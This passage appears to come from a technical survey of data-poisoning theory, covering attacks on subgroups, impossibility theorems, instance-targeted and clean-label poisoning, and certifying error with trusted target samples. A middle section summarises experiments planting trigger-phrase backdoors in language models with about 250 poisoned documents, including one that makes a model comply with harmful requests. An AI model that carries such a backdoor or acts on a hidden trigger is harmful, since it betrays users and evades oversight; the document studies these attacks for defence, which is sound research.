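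The attacks targeted 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the Adult data, excluding groups that the clean model already got wrong. When the two classes overlapped heavily, most groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest to attack of the four illustrated groups needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. When the classes were well separated, difficulty varied much more, and the four illustrated groups needed between 5% and 36%.

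Groups were harder to attack when a classifier that misclassified them had to do much worse on the clean data as a whole. This was the best predictor of difficulty, while group size and the clean model's accuracy on the group did not predict it. In the terms of the derivation, a group is vulnerable if some classifier disagrees with the true rule on the group but on little else. A linear classifier can easily misclassify a group at the edge of its class, but to misclassify a group surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours, it must also misclassify many of those neighbours.

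This property can be hard to recognise from a description of the group. In the Adult data, Rose and colleagues compared two groups of female clerical workers that were similar in size and that the clean model classified perfectly. Attacking the women recorded as "not in family" took poison equal to 7% of the clean data, while 2% was enough for those recorded as "unmarried". Both figures come from particular attacks, so a better attack might need less.

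More flexible models should be easier to attack, because they can change their predictions on a group without changing them elsewhere. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 1,626 experiments with models of different sizes, in which the adversary flipped the labels of existing group members. With half the group's labels flipped, the average increase in error was 82% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on the Adult data, and 27% higher on CivilComments, a collection of internet comments. There was no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. With two thirds flipped, the largest models did worse on all three, by 89% on Adult, 45% on CivilComments and 22% on CelebA.

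Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as Buddhist, the attack raised the smallest language model's error by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. The smallest groups were hard to poison at any model size, because the models did not extend the wrong labels to unseen members of those groups.

Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger groups were easier to attack is compatible with the bound 2η/p, which is largest for small groups, because the bound describes the harm that the data permit, not the harm that a particular training method will cause. The finding is also compatible with that of Rose and colleagues, who found no effect of group size, because the two studies measured poison differently. Gupta and colleagues fixed the share of flipped labels within the group, so larger groups received more poison, whereas Rose and colleagues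 measured poison relative to the whole dataset.

All three studies show that a small amount of poisoned data can cause large errors on a group. They used models that are small by current standards, so their figures are not estimates for today's systems.

### A theorem that rules out defences

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no learner can resist an attack on a group. The theorem has five premises.

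1. The inputs fall into k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
2. The learner gives one label, 0 or 1, to the whole of each group.
3. That label depends only on the training labels within the group.
4. The learner chooses the label that makes the fewest mistakes there, so it follows the majority.
5. The adversary can add as many examples as the smallest group has in the training data.

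With n clean examples, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. The adversary copies each example in that group and gives the copy the opposite label. The group then has as many flipped labels as original ones, and a learner that sees only this sample cannot tell which are genuine. By the theorem, the learner keeps its original classifier with probability below one half. Strictly, if all the group's labels agreed before the attack, the copies only produce a tie, and the adversary needs one more example to be sure of changing the label.

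When one group is much smaller than the others, n/k overstates the number of poisoned examples required. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn added examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). For 1,000 clean examples, five groups and α = 1%, fewer than 20 added examples are enough with probability at least 99.3%, while the general formula gives 200. Gupta and colleagues extend the theorem to an adversary who flips existing labels, and to any group, not just the smallest.

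The proof is a special case of the argument with two rules, in which g and h disagree on one entire group. Its conclusion depends on the premises about the learner. Jagielski and colleagues cite work showing that such local decisions occur in nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, and in linear models with more parameters than necessary. For neural networks, the cited proof covers only certain shallow, wide networks trained on data without too many wrong labels, and the evidence for neural networks in general is empirical. A network whose decisions about a group also depend on neighbouring groups violates the third premise. The linear classifiers that resisted attack did so because correct examples outside the group kept the decision boundary from moving.

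A trusted labelled target sample also removes the third premise, because the learner no longer depends on the group's training labels alone. In the simple case where everyone in the group has the same correct label, one trusted example is enough to identify the correct rule. Unlabelled examples do not help, because they look the same under both rules. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar exception for a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, but note that the defender would need to know which groups an adversary might attack.

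### A fraction or a number of examples

All the limits so far treat the budget as a fraction of the data. For web data, the fraction an adversary could realistically control may be small but significant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used dataset for training language models. At that rate, 2η/p gives no protection to any group that makes up less than 0.54% of the data.

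Their own experiments suggest that a much smaller share can be enough for one kind of attack. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The larger models trained on more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

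Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the second, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

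Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

These results do not contradict the limits derived above. If an adversary alters k examples out of n, then η = k/n, and the bound for a group becomes

2η/p = 2k/(pn).

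The denominator pn is the expected number of clean examples from the group. If the group has 50,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned ones allow a target error of at most 1%, but if it has only 500 clean documents, the bound is useless. A larger dataset dilutes a fixed number of poisoned documents if it contains proportionally more examples of the group.

A trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so pn stays near zero however large the dataset is, and no clean examples counteract the poison. The number of poisoned documents needed then presumably depends on how many the model requires to learn the behaviour. The threat model here excludes triggers, but the same reasoning applies to natural targets that are almost absent from the training data, such as a rare disease or a little-known person. For these targets, a budget that is a small fraction of the whole dataset may still allow far more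 poison than the adversary needs.

The formula assumes a learner that fits nearly all the data and a hypothesis class whose VC dimension is small relative to n. Neither assumption is established for large language models, so even for common topics, 2k/(pn) is only a guide to how dilution might work, not a certificate.

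## When the adversary knows the test point

The limits so far apply to an adversary who must choose one corrupted training set for the whole target distribution. In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the test example first and can corrupt the training data differently for each one. This can do many times more harm with the same budget.

### The order of moves

Write 1[L(S′)(x) ≠ y] for a quantity that is 1 if the learner trained on S′ mislabels x and 0 if it does not. Against a distribution, the adversary picks S′ before the test example comes from T, so the harm is

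W(S) = max over S′ in B(S) of the average over (x, y) of 1[L(S′)(x) ≠ y].

If the adversary sees the test example first, the maximum and the average change places:

V(S) = average over (x, y) of the max over S′ in B(S) of 1[L(S′)(x) ≠ y].

V(S) is the vulnerable share of T, meaning the probability of drawing an example on which some attack within the budget causes an error.

W(S) is never larger than V(S), because the error that any fixed S′ in B(S) causes on an example is at most the largest error that any sample in B(S) could cause there, and averaging over T preserves the inequality. A guarantee against an adversary who knows the test example therefore also holds against one who knows only T.

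The converse fails because, as in the cut-off example, one corrupted sample can move the learned cut-off up or down but not both. The attack on nineteen neighbouring examples and its mirror image each give a target error of about 20%, but about 39% of T is vulnerable.

The published results in this section bound the vulnerable share when test examples come from D. As before, the bounds extend to another target T. If no event is more than C times as likely under T as under D, T's vulnerable share is at most C times D's. When T is a single rare input, C is so large that the bound is useless. A learner may be able to protect most test points, but not every point an adversary might choose.

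### Budgets that grow more slowly than the sample

Gao and colleagues asked when PAC learning is still possible against this adversary in the realizable setting. Let b be the number of examples the adversary may replace. If b/n tends to zero as n grows, every class learnable from clean data remains learnable.

Their simplest learner trains on a random subsample of √(n/b) examples. With a million examples and b = 100, it uses 100 of them, and the chance that the subsample includes any altered example is at most 1%. As n grows, the subsample grows and this chance shrinks.

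The method fails if the adversary knows which examples the learner will pick. For that case, Gao and colleagues divide the data into √(bn) blocks, train a classifier on each block and predict by majority vote. In the same example, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, and the altered examples can affect at most 100 blocks, or 1% of the votes. Voting also makes it possible to certify single predictions. However, the resulting classifier may lie outside the original class. For instance, a majority vote of intervals can assign 1 to two separate stretches of the line.

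### Budgets in proportion to the sample

If the adversary can alter a fixed fraction of the data, however small, a learner may fail on almost every test point. Gao and colleagues prove this with two circles in three-dimensional space. Half of the inputs lie on a circle at height 1 and have label 1, and the other half lie on a circle of the same size at height −1 and have label 0. The classifiers are planes through the origin, and the horizontal plane makes no errors.

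Suppose the test point is on the upper circle. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc centred on that point, and on the arc of the lower circle directly opposite through the origin. Together the two arcs have probability mass two thirds of η. A tilted plane through the origin fits all the corrupted labels, but any plane that labels the test point correctly misclassifies some of the examples. A learner that fits the whole sample is therefore wrong on the test point. The adversary can do this wherever the test point lies, so almost all of D is vulnerable, even though no single corrupted sample can raise the error much above 2η.

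The theorem covers every learner that would reach arbitrarily small error on clean data, including learners that return something other than a plane. The corrupted sample looks exactly like a clean sample labelled by the tilted plane, and a PAC learner must be able to learn that rule too.

Most inputs can be vulnerable even when the learner knows the input distribution. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Gao and colleagues show that planes through the centre are learnable only if b·√d grows more slowly than n. In high dimensions almost every input lies close to the boundary, typically at a distance of about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, tilting the plane by 1.8 degrees changes the labels of only 1% of inputs, but for more than 99% of inputs, a tilt of that size in some direction would change the label. An adversary with η = 1% and enough data can therefore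 cause an error on nearly any point it chooses.

### The price of a large class

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, when η is a fixed fraction, the lowest achievable vulnerable share in the realizable setting is of order dη. Their learner also takes a vote, but its blocks stay the same size as n grows. It makes about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each.

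1. On clean data, an optimal learner trained on one block has an expected error of at most 7dη.
2. On a random test example, the average share of wrong votes is then also at most 7dη. The probability that a sixth or more of the votes are wrong is at most six times that, or 42dη.
3. The adversary can alter examples in at most ηn blocks, which is no more than about a sixth of them.
4. Outside the unlucky cases in step 2, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right.

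For the two circles, d = 3. With η = 0.1%, the voting learner is guaranteed to have at most 12.6% of points vulnerable, whereas under Gao and colleagues' theorem almost every point is vulnerable at any fixed η. Both results are correct, since the voting learner does not meet the theorem's condition. Each block has about 143 examples, of which fewer than 0.1 on average come from the flipped arcs. Most of the classifiers are therefore trained without any flipped labels, and the arcs do not change the vote. The same would happen if the labels on the arcs were genuine, and the learner would then be wrong there however much clean data it had. A learner that can pick up such small exceptions from clean data will also pick up false ones planted by an adversary.

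The factor d arises because the adversary can use its whole budget on whichever part of the input space the test point comes from. Take a class that can label 20 inputs in every possible way, so that d is at least 20, and let η = 1%. Suppose 19 of the inputs are rare, each with slightly under 2% of the probability under D, and the last has the remaining 62% or so. With a large sample, the adversary can flip just over half the labels of any one rare input.

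| Learner | Share of D wrong if the adversary knows only D | Vulnerable share if the adversary knows the test example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the majority label for each input | 2% | 38% |
| Copies the label of a random training example with the same input | 1% | 19% |

An adversary who knows only D can overturn the majority label for one rare input, while an adversary who knows the test example can do so for whichever of the 19 rare inputs comes up. Having the learner copy one of the input's labels at random, instead of taking the majority, halves the harm, because at most about half the labels of any rare input are wrong.

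No learner can guarantee an error below about 19% when the adversary knows the test point, because the adversary can use the coin-toss attack on the test input's labels. The learner is then wrong half the time on inputs that together make up 38% of D.

These figures come from a short derivation for this example, and the constants in the published theorem are much looser. For d = 20 and η = 1%, Hanneke and colleagues' lower limit of (d−1)η/16 is 1.2%, and their upper limit of 42dη exceeds 100%. At this d, the upper limit is informative only when η is below about 0.12%. The theorem establishes that harm grows in proportion to both d and η, so "about 20%" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, compared with a limit of 2% for an adversary who knows only D.

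### Noisy labels and the poisoned coin

In the agnostic setting, deterministic learners fail even when the class is as simple as possible. Hanneke and colleagues show this using a game with only one input, where the labels are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The adversary sees all n + 1 tosses and may alter a share η of the first n.

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. In a million tosses, the number of heads is within 1,000 of half a million about 95% of the time, so the adversary can usually reverse the majority by changing 1,000 tosses, or 0.1% of them. The adversary does this whenever the majority would have predicted the final toss correctly. The majority would already have been wrong half the time, so the learner's error rises from 50% to about 98%. An adversary who had to act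 before the final toss would gain nothing, since any prediction about a fair coin is wrong half the time.

Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. A reasonable rule predicts tails if every toss is tails and heads if every toss is heads. As the bias changes from one extreme to the other, the probability that the rule predicts heads changes continuously, so at some bias it is exactly one half. A theorem of Talagrand's implies that, at this bias, changing a few multiples of √n tosses is enough to reverse the prediction for nearly every sample. For a million tosses, about 3,800 changes are enough for all but about one sample in a million. An adversary who chooses a coin with this bias can therefore make the learner wrong almost every time.

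A deterministic learner can still guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of the lowest error in the class, plus a term of order dη. This bound is useful only when the labels contain little noise.

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomised learners could do better. Chornomaz and colleagues show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that they can. The lowest achievable excess error over the best classifier in the class on clean data is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

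The square root appears even with a single coin. Let F(p) be the probability that a learner predicts heads after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The version of the argument below uses η = 1%.

1. If p = 0.6, predicting tails is wrong 60% of the time and predicting heads 40%. To stay within 5 percentage points of the lowest error on clean data, the learner must predict heads at least three quarters of the time. If p = 0.4, it must predict heads at most a quarter of the time.
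2. F therefore rises by at least 0.5 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. Divide this range into ten steps of width 0.02. In at least one of them, F rises by 0.05 or more.
3. The adversary chooses a coin whose bias is in the middle of that step. If the final toss is heads, it turns 1% of the tosses from heads to tails, and if the final toss is tails, it does the reverse. The sample then looks like clean tosses of a coin at the lower or upper end of the step.
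4. The excess error is at least half the rise in F across the step, or 2.5 percentage points.

For general η, the same steps give √η/4 if the sample is large enough that random variation in the number of altered tosses is negligible. The learner has to switch from predicting tails to predicting heads somewhere. An adversary can easily exploit an abrupt switch, but a gradual one causes more errors on clean data, so the best compromise spreads the switch over a range of biases about √η wide.

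For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, one for each of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Each coin accounts for 1/d of the data, so an adversary who knows which coin the learner will be tested on can alter a share dη of its tosses. Replacing η with dη in the single-coin bound √η gives an excess error of order √(dη). The proof draws each coin's bias independently at random so that the learner cannot infer one from the others. More data do not help, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the excess error is of this order for infinitely many sample sizes.

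### Learners that switch gradually

For one coin, a learner can make the switch gradual by taking a majority vote over a random subsample of about 1/η tosses. With η = 1% and a subsample of 101 tosses, about one altered toss is included on average, and a single toss rarely changes the result. On a fair coin, the attack adds about 8 percentage points to the error, compared with nearly 50 when the vote uses the whole sample.

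Subsampling does not give the optimal rate for general classes, because changing a few examples may completely change the classifier that a learner returns. Chornomaz and colleagues instead pick each classifier h in a finite class with a probability proportional to

exp(−t · empirical error of h).

When t is large, the learner almost always chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes, so a small attack can change its choice. Lowering t makes the choice more stable but also more random. With N classifiers, the randomness raises the average empirical error by at most (ln N)/t. An attack changes each classifier's empirical error by at most η, which changes the probability of any prediction by at most 4tη. Setting t = √(ln N/η) makes both effects of order √(η·ln N).

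With two classifiers and η = 1%, t is about 8.3. The learner then still has a 30% chance of selecting a classifier whose empirical error is 10 percentage points higher than the other's, so stability reduces its accuracy on clean data.

This selection rule is the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, a field that aims to keep a program's output from revealing any one person's record. Differential privacy requires that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. This implies a weaker guarantee for changes to a group of records, such as those a poisoner alters. In the example above, with 10,000 training examples, changing one record multiplies the probability of selecting either classifier by at most e^0.0017, and changing the 100 records in the budget multiplies it by at most e^0.17, an increase of 18%.

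An infinite class needs one more step, since ln N is infinite. The learner draws a random subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples from one half of the data and keeps one classifier for each labelling that the class can produce on the subsample. It then applies the exponential rule to these classifiers, using the other half of the data. For d = 20 and η = 0.01%, the subsample has about 220 examples and contains an altered one less than 5% of the time.

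As in the realizable case, the constants are loose. For d = 20 and η = 1%, √(dη) is about 45%, but the theorem's lower limit is 1.2% and its upper limit exceeds 100%.

### When the adversary sees the random bits

If the adversary knows which 101 tosses a randomized learner will use, it can overwrite all of them and cause an error every time. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid this without secrecy. Any learner that resists an adversary who cannot see its random bits can be converted into one that has the same guarantee when the bits are public.

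The converted learner computes the probability a(x) that the original learner predicts 1 for the input x, taken over the original learner's random choices. It then draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most a(x).

Suppose the correct label is 1, a(x) is 0.70 on the clean sample, and the best attack lowers it to 0.62. An adversary who cannot see the original learner's random bits causes an error with probability 38%. Against the converted learner, the same attack succeeds exactly when r is above 0.62, which also has probability 38%. Knowing r does not help the adversary find a better attack, because the sample that lowers a(x) the most is the best choice for every r.

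Once r is known, the learner is deterministic, and a deterministic learner fails on some coin. That coin depends on r, but the data distribution is fixed before the learner draws r. The guarantee would fail if the adversary could choose the distribution after seeing r.

### Correctly labelled additions

In the realizable setting, an adversary who can only add correctly labelled examples does little harm to a learner's average error over D, since a learner that fits every example keeps its usual error bound. Such an adversary can do more harm at a single test point. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who knows the test point and can add any number of correctly labelled examples. A point is attackable if some set of additions makes the learner mislabel it. A class is robustly learnable if, for any ε and δ, a large enough clean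 sample makes the probability of drawing an attackable point at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ. This must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs. Any class that is not PAC learnable is therefore not robustly learnable.

The cut-off class is not difficult, because the adversary can attack only points between the nearest clean examples on either side of the true cut-off. With 1,000 clean examples, this gap contains at most 0.74% of D and 7.4% of T with 95% probability.

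In general, a learner that fits every example is safe wherever all the classifiers that fit the clean sample agree. As Blum and colleagues note, the region where they disagree can be large even when few points are attackable. Suppose each classifier assigns the label 1 to a single number in the interval from 0 to 1, and the label 0 to every other number. After any number of examples labelled 0, the classifiers that fit them still disagree on every unseen number. But a learner that predicts 1 only for a number it has already seen with that label will never wrongly predict 1, whatever correctly labelled examples the adversary adds.

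Some classes that are easy to learn from clean data are not robustly learnable. For example, let each rule pick a line in the plane and give one label to the points on it and the other label to all other points. This class has VC dimension 5, so it is PAC learnable, but comparing two cases shows that it is not robustly learnable.

- The points on line A have the label 0 and all others have the label 1. D is uniform on a stretch of A, and so is the test point x. The adversary draws a line B through x at random and adds n points from B, correctly labelled 1.
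- The points on line B have the label 1 and all others have the label 0. D is uniform on a stretch of B, and so is x. The adversary draws a line A through x at random and adds n points from A, correctly labelled 0.

In both cases, the learner sees n points labelled 0 along one line and n points labelled 1 along another, and the lines cross at x. If the lines are placed at random over a large region, the learner cannot tell the cases apart from the data, but the correct label of x is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Averaged over the two cases, any learner mislabels x at least half the time, however large n is.

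Here, a learner that fits every training example returns one of two rules, each wrong on at most one point in the support of D. A single point has probability zero under D, so the rule learned from any one corrupted sample has zero error under D. But an adversary who chooses the corruption knowing the test point can cause an error on about half of all test points or more.

The attack needs about as many added examples as clean ones. Gao and colleagues' proofs also cover an adversary who adds and removes examples, so the class is learnable again if the number of additions grows more slowly than n.

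## Certifying with labelled examples from the target distribution

The guarantees so far depend on the contamination rate, the class of classifiers and the difference between D and T, and many have constants too large to give a useful number. A defender with a trusted labelled sample from T can avoid these difficulties by training only on the data sample and testing only on the target sample.

### Train on one sample, test on the other

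The learner trains on the corrupted sample S′ and returns a classifier h, which then stays fixed. The defender counts the mistakes that h makes on m labelled examples from T that had no influence on h. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ,

err_T(h) ≤ share of mistakes on the target sample + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

As with any test on fresh examples, the bound does not depend on η and holds even if the adversary wrote the whole data sample. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for m = 1,000 and 1.7 points for m = 5,000.

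The next table applies this to the cut-off example with 1,000 target examples, assuming the share of mistakes on them equals the true error. The last column gives the exact binomial limit, which is the highest error rate at which that many mistakes or fewer would occur at least 5% of the time.

| Data sample | Target error | Hoeffding certificate | Exact binomial certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
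| Ten examples relabelled just above 0.55 | 10% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Ten relabelled beyond nine unchanged ones | 19.5% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when mistakes are rare, because it allows for the variation of a classifier that is wrong half the time. If h makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, the exact limit on its error rate is 0.3%.

Many practical defences already assume some trusted data. The defender in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), for instance, has 250 examples guaranteed to be clean. If those were random draws from T, a test on them would have a margin of 7.7 points.

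### If the adversary has seen the target sample

The target sample is sealed if the adversary knew nothing about it when choosing S′, and exposed otherwise. A bad classifier can make no mistakes on an exposed sample. For example, suppose the data sample has 100,000 examples and the target sample has 1,000. T is a group that makes up 1% of D, and all its members have the same correct label. The learner copies the label of the nearest training example. With η = 2%, the adversary can relabel the roughly 1,000 group members in the data sample and insert correctly labelled copies of all 1,000 target examples. The classifier then makes no mistakes on the target sample, but for a new member of the group, the nearest training example has the wrong label about half the time, so the target error is about 50%.

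With an exposed sample, the bound must hold simultaneously for every classifier that training could return, so the correction for testing several candidates must count them all. For a million classifiers and m = 1,000, the margin is 9.2 points. The bound is useful only if the class is small. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the margin stays above 100 points until the target sample has about 5.5 million examples.

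Partial exposure of the target sample weakens the certificate less than full exposure. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that k bits of information about a sample can take at most 2^k values, so multiplying the failure probability by 2^k covers every case. Suppose a company publishes the number of mistakes its model makes on a secret target sample of 1,000 examples, and an adversary reads two such scores before poisoning the data for the next model. Each score has 1,001 possible values, which makes about a million pairs. For any given pair, the adversary's choice does not depend on the sample, so covering all the pairs again gives a margin of 9.2 points for the next model.

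### If the target sample is partly corrupted

Suppose the adversary can also alter a share ρ of the target examples. The classifier's mistakes on the original target sample exceed its mistakes on the altered one by at most ρm, so the certificate needs only an extra ρ:

err_T(h) ≤ share of mistakes on the altered target sample + ρ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With ρ = 1% and m = 1,000, the total margin is 4.9 percentage points. This margin holds even if the adversary chooses which target examples to alter after seeing h, provided the original target sample had no influence on h.

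Other uses of trusted data can be much more sensitive to a few poisoned examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that need a clean set of examples, mostly against attacks that plant a hidden trigger. One defence detected 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Another, which tries to remove triggers, left the attack with a success rate of 13% when its set was clean and 82% when eight of its 1,000 examples were poisoned. A few bad examples can change how these defences treat all the others, whereas each bad example changes a count of mistakes by at most one.

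A defender with no trusted source might try to pick clean examples out of the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting wrong labels but still missed many. When an attack altered only the images, human inspection did little better than random selection. Zeng and colleagues' own method splits the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, and it produced fully clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. Such a subset can support the defences they studied, but it cannot replace the target sample, because the method selects examples that resemble one another. Even a clean subset is therefore not a random draw from T, and a classifier may make far fewer mistakes on it than on T.

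### Splitting one poisoned pool

Practitioners usually obtain test data by setting aside a random part of the data they already have. If that data is poisoned, the training and test sets are poisoned at about the same rate, so the test measures error on the poisoned data rather than on the target distribution.

In the cut-off example, suppose the pool has 100,000 examples and the adversary relabels the 1,000 or so between 0.55 and 0.56. The defender trains on one random half and tests on the other. A cut-off of 0.56 fits both halves almost perfectly, so the test error is near zero, but the target error is 10%.

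The test result is still usable if the defender knows η and C, the limit on how much more likely any event is under T than under D. Ignoring sampling error,

err_T(h) ≤ C · (share of mistakes on the held-out half + η).

This gives 10 · (0 + 1%) = 10% here, exactly the harm done. But the defender has lost the certificate's main advantage, which was that it required neither number.

### Testing more than once

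Even a sealed target sample becomes less reliable if the defender uses it to tune the model. Dwork and colleagues list common ways this happens, such as adjusting a training setting after each test, selecting features, or deciding when to stop training.

The effect can be large. Suppose the labels in T are coin tosses, so every classifier has an error of 50%. A defender tests 1,000 random classifiers on 1,000 target examples, reverses those that do worse than chance, and combines them in a majority vote. Each classifier then beats chance on the target sample by an average of only 1.3 points, by luck. The vote adds up these small advantages and is wrong on only about 21% of the sample, but its error on new examples is still 50%. The correction for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance would allow for a gap of only 7 points, and it does not apply here because the defender built the vote from the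 test results.

Honest tuning seems to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants repeatedly saw their scores on one test set, while a second test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This supports reusing a test set in practice, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a certificate needs.

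The simplest remedy, which Kaggle uses, is to split the target sample into one part for tuning and another for a single final test. If target examples are too scarce for that, the defender can limit what each test reveals. Suppose someone else holds the target sample and answers only "pass" or "fail", and the defender stops at the first pass. Every earlier answer is "fail", so the defender could have written down the whole sequence of classifiers in advance. The usual correction for k candidates therefore applies even though the defender reacts to the answers. For 100 attempts and m = 1,000, the margin is 6.2 points. If the defender continues until the third pass, up to 166,750 different classifiers could be tested, depending on the answers, and the margin rises to 8.7 points. This is a version of SparseValidate, one of two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose.

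Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a classifier's error on the training data with its error on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training error. Otherwise, it returns the held-out error plus random noise and uses one unit of a fixed budget. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number that use the budget stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit and proposes a method that handles a more general class of hypotheses.

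Thresholdout's guarantee is much weaker at realistic sample sizes. For 1,000 tests, a budget of ten, accuracy to within 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out examples, compared with about 500 for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance. Poisoning also makes the method less suitable, because nearly every test uses up budget if the error on the poisoned data sample regularly differs from the error on T. The defender would then need a second trusted sample to make the comparison.

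### Choosing from a short list

The defender can also use the target sample to choose a model. Suppose there are 20 candidates, all fixed before any is tested on the sample. With m target examples, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that any of the 20 measured errors differs from the true target error by more than t at 40·exp(−2mt²). About 1,340 examples are enough to keep all 20 within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

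The defender then picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes, whose true error is at most 10 percentage points above that of the best candidate. Reducing this gap to 5 points takes about 5,350 examples. If some candidate makes no errors on T, about 120 examples are enough to eliminate every candidate whose error exceeds 5%.

The defender must still produce a list that contains a good candidate. This is easy if, for example, the data come from 20 suppliers and at least one is honest, because the defender can train one classifier on each supplier's data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the harder case in which the good examples are mixed in with the rest. A share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest, where α may be far below one half, and the rest may be arbitrary.

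No learner can then be sure of returning one good answer. If α is one half, the adversary can make the bad half an exact copy of the good half, shifted by a large distance, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. But a learner could return both answers. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and co-authors introduced in 2008, the learner returns a short list that must contain at least one accurate answer. In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced, the learner also receives a few verified examples and uses them to choose from the list. For a list of L candidates, the number of verified examples needed grows only as ln L.

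Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives every data point its own copy of the model's parameters and fits all the copies together while keeping them within a small ellipse. Bad points can influence good points' copies only by changing the ellipse's shape. If they change it much, they stand out as outliers, and the algorithm removes them. To estimate a distribution's mean, the algorithm returns about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is within order √(ln(2/α)/α) standard deviations of the true mean.

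Their general theorem guarantees little for classification. It bounds a linear classifier's excess logistic loss by a quantity of order 1/√α, which is at least of order 1. A model that assigns probability one half to both labels of every input already has a loss of only 0.69. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) treats classification directly, using labels from a crowd of workers most of whom may be adversarial. It also lets the learner ask workers to compare pairs of examples.

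*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows clearly how a learner can still use data when most of it is untrusted. Each of many reviewers answers yes or no about r items chosen at random, and a share α of the reviewers always answer correctly. Any r items have 2^r possible patterns of answers. If α exceeds 1/2^r, the correct pattern makes up more than 1/2^r of all reviews of those items, so at least one other pattern falls below that share, and the learner can rule it out. Ruling out one pattern for every set of r items leaves a class of answer sheets in which no r items can take every combination of values. The VC dimension of that class is therefore less than r, so the learner can get nearly all the items right using a number of verified answers that does not depend on how many items there are.

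With ten items per reviewer, this works if just over one reviewer in 1,024 is reliable. At exactly one in 1,024, the unreliable reviewers can make all patterns equally common, so the reviews contain no information. But the number of reviewers must be on the order of the number of items to the power r.

More accurate lists can also be very expensive. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, consider Gaussian data in many dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. They show that reaching any chosen accuracy ε requires a list whose size L is exponential in

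(ln(1/α))²/ε²,

however many dimensions there are. About (ln L)/ε² trusted examples then identify a good candidate. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, then for α = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, ln L is 192 and the defender needs about 19,200 trusted examples. Averaging trusted examples alone takes about 100 per dimension for the same accuracy, so the untrusted data reduce the number required only above about 192 dimensions. The algorithm's running time, however, grows roughly as the number of dimensions to the power ln L. The theorem proves that a minority of good data can be enough for high accuracy, but the method is not practical at these settings.

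A defender might also save effort by choosing which examples to verify. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies learners that pick individual untrusted examples for an expert to check. If a tenth of the data is good, a learner that picks examples at random needs about 10,000 checks to find 1,000 good ones. Examples that a learner selects because they are informative are not random draws from T, so the defender still needs a separate random sample from T to certify the learner's error.

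### Weighting untrusted sources

If the data come in separate batches from known sources, the defender can weight each source instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) give each source i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and train on the weighted data. They choose the weights by comparing each source with a small trusted sample from T.

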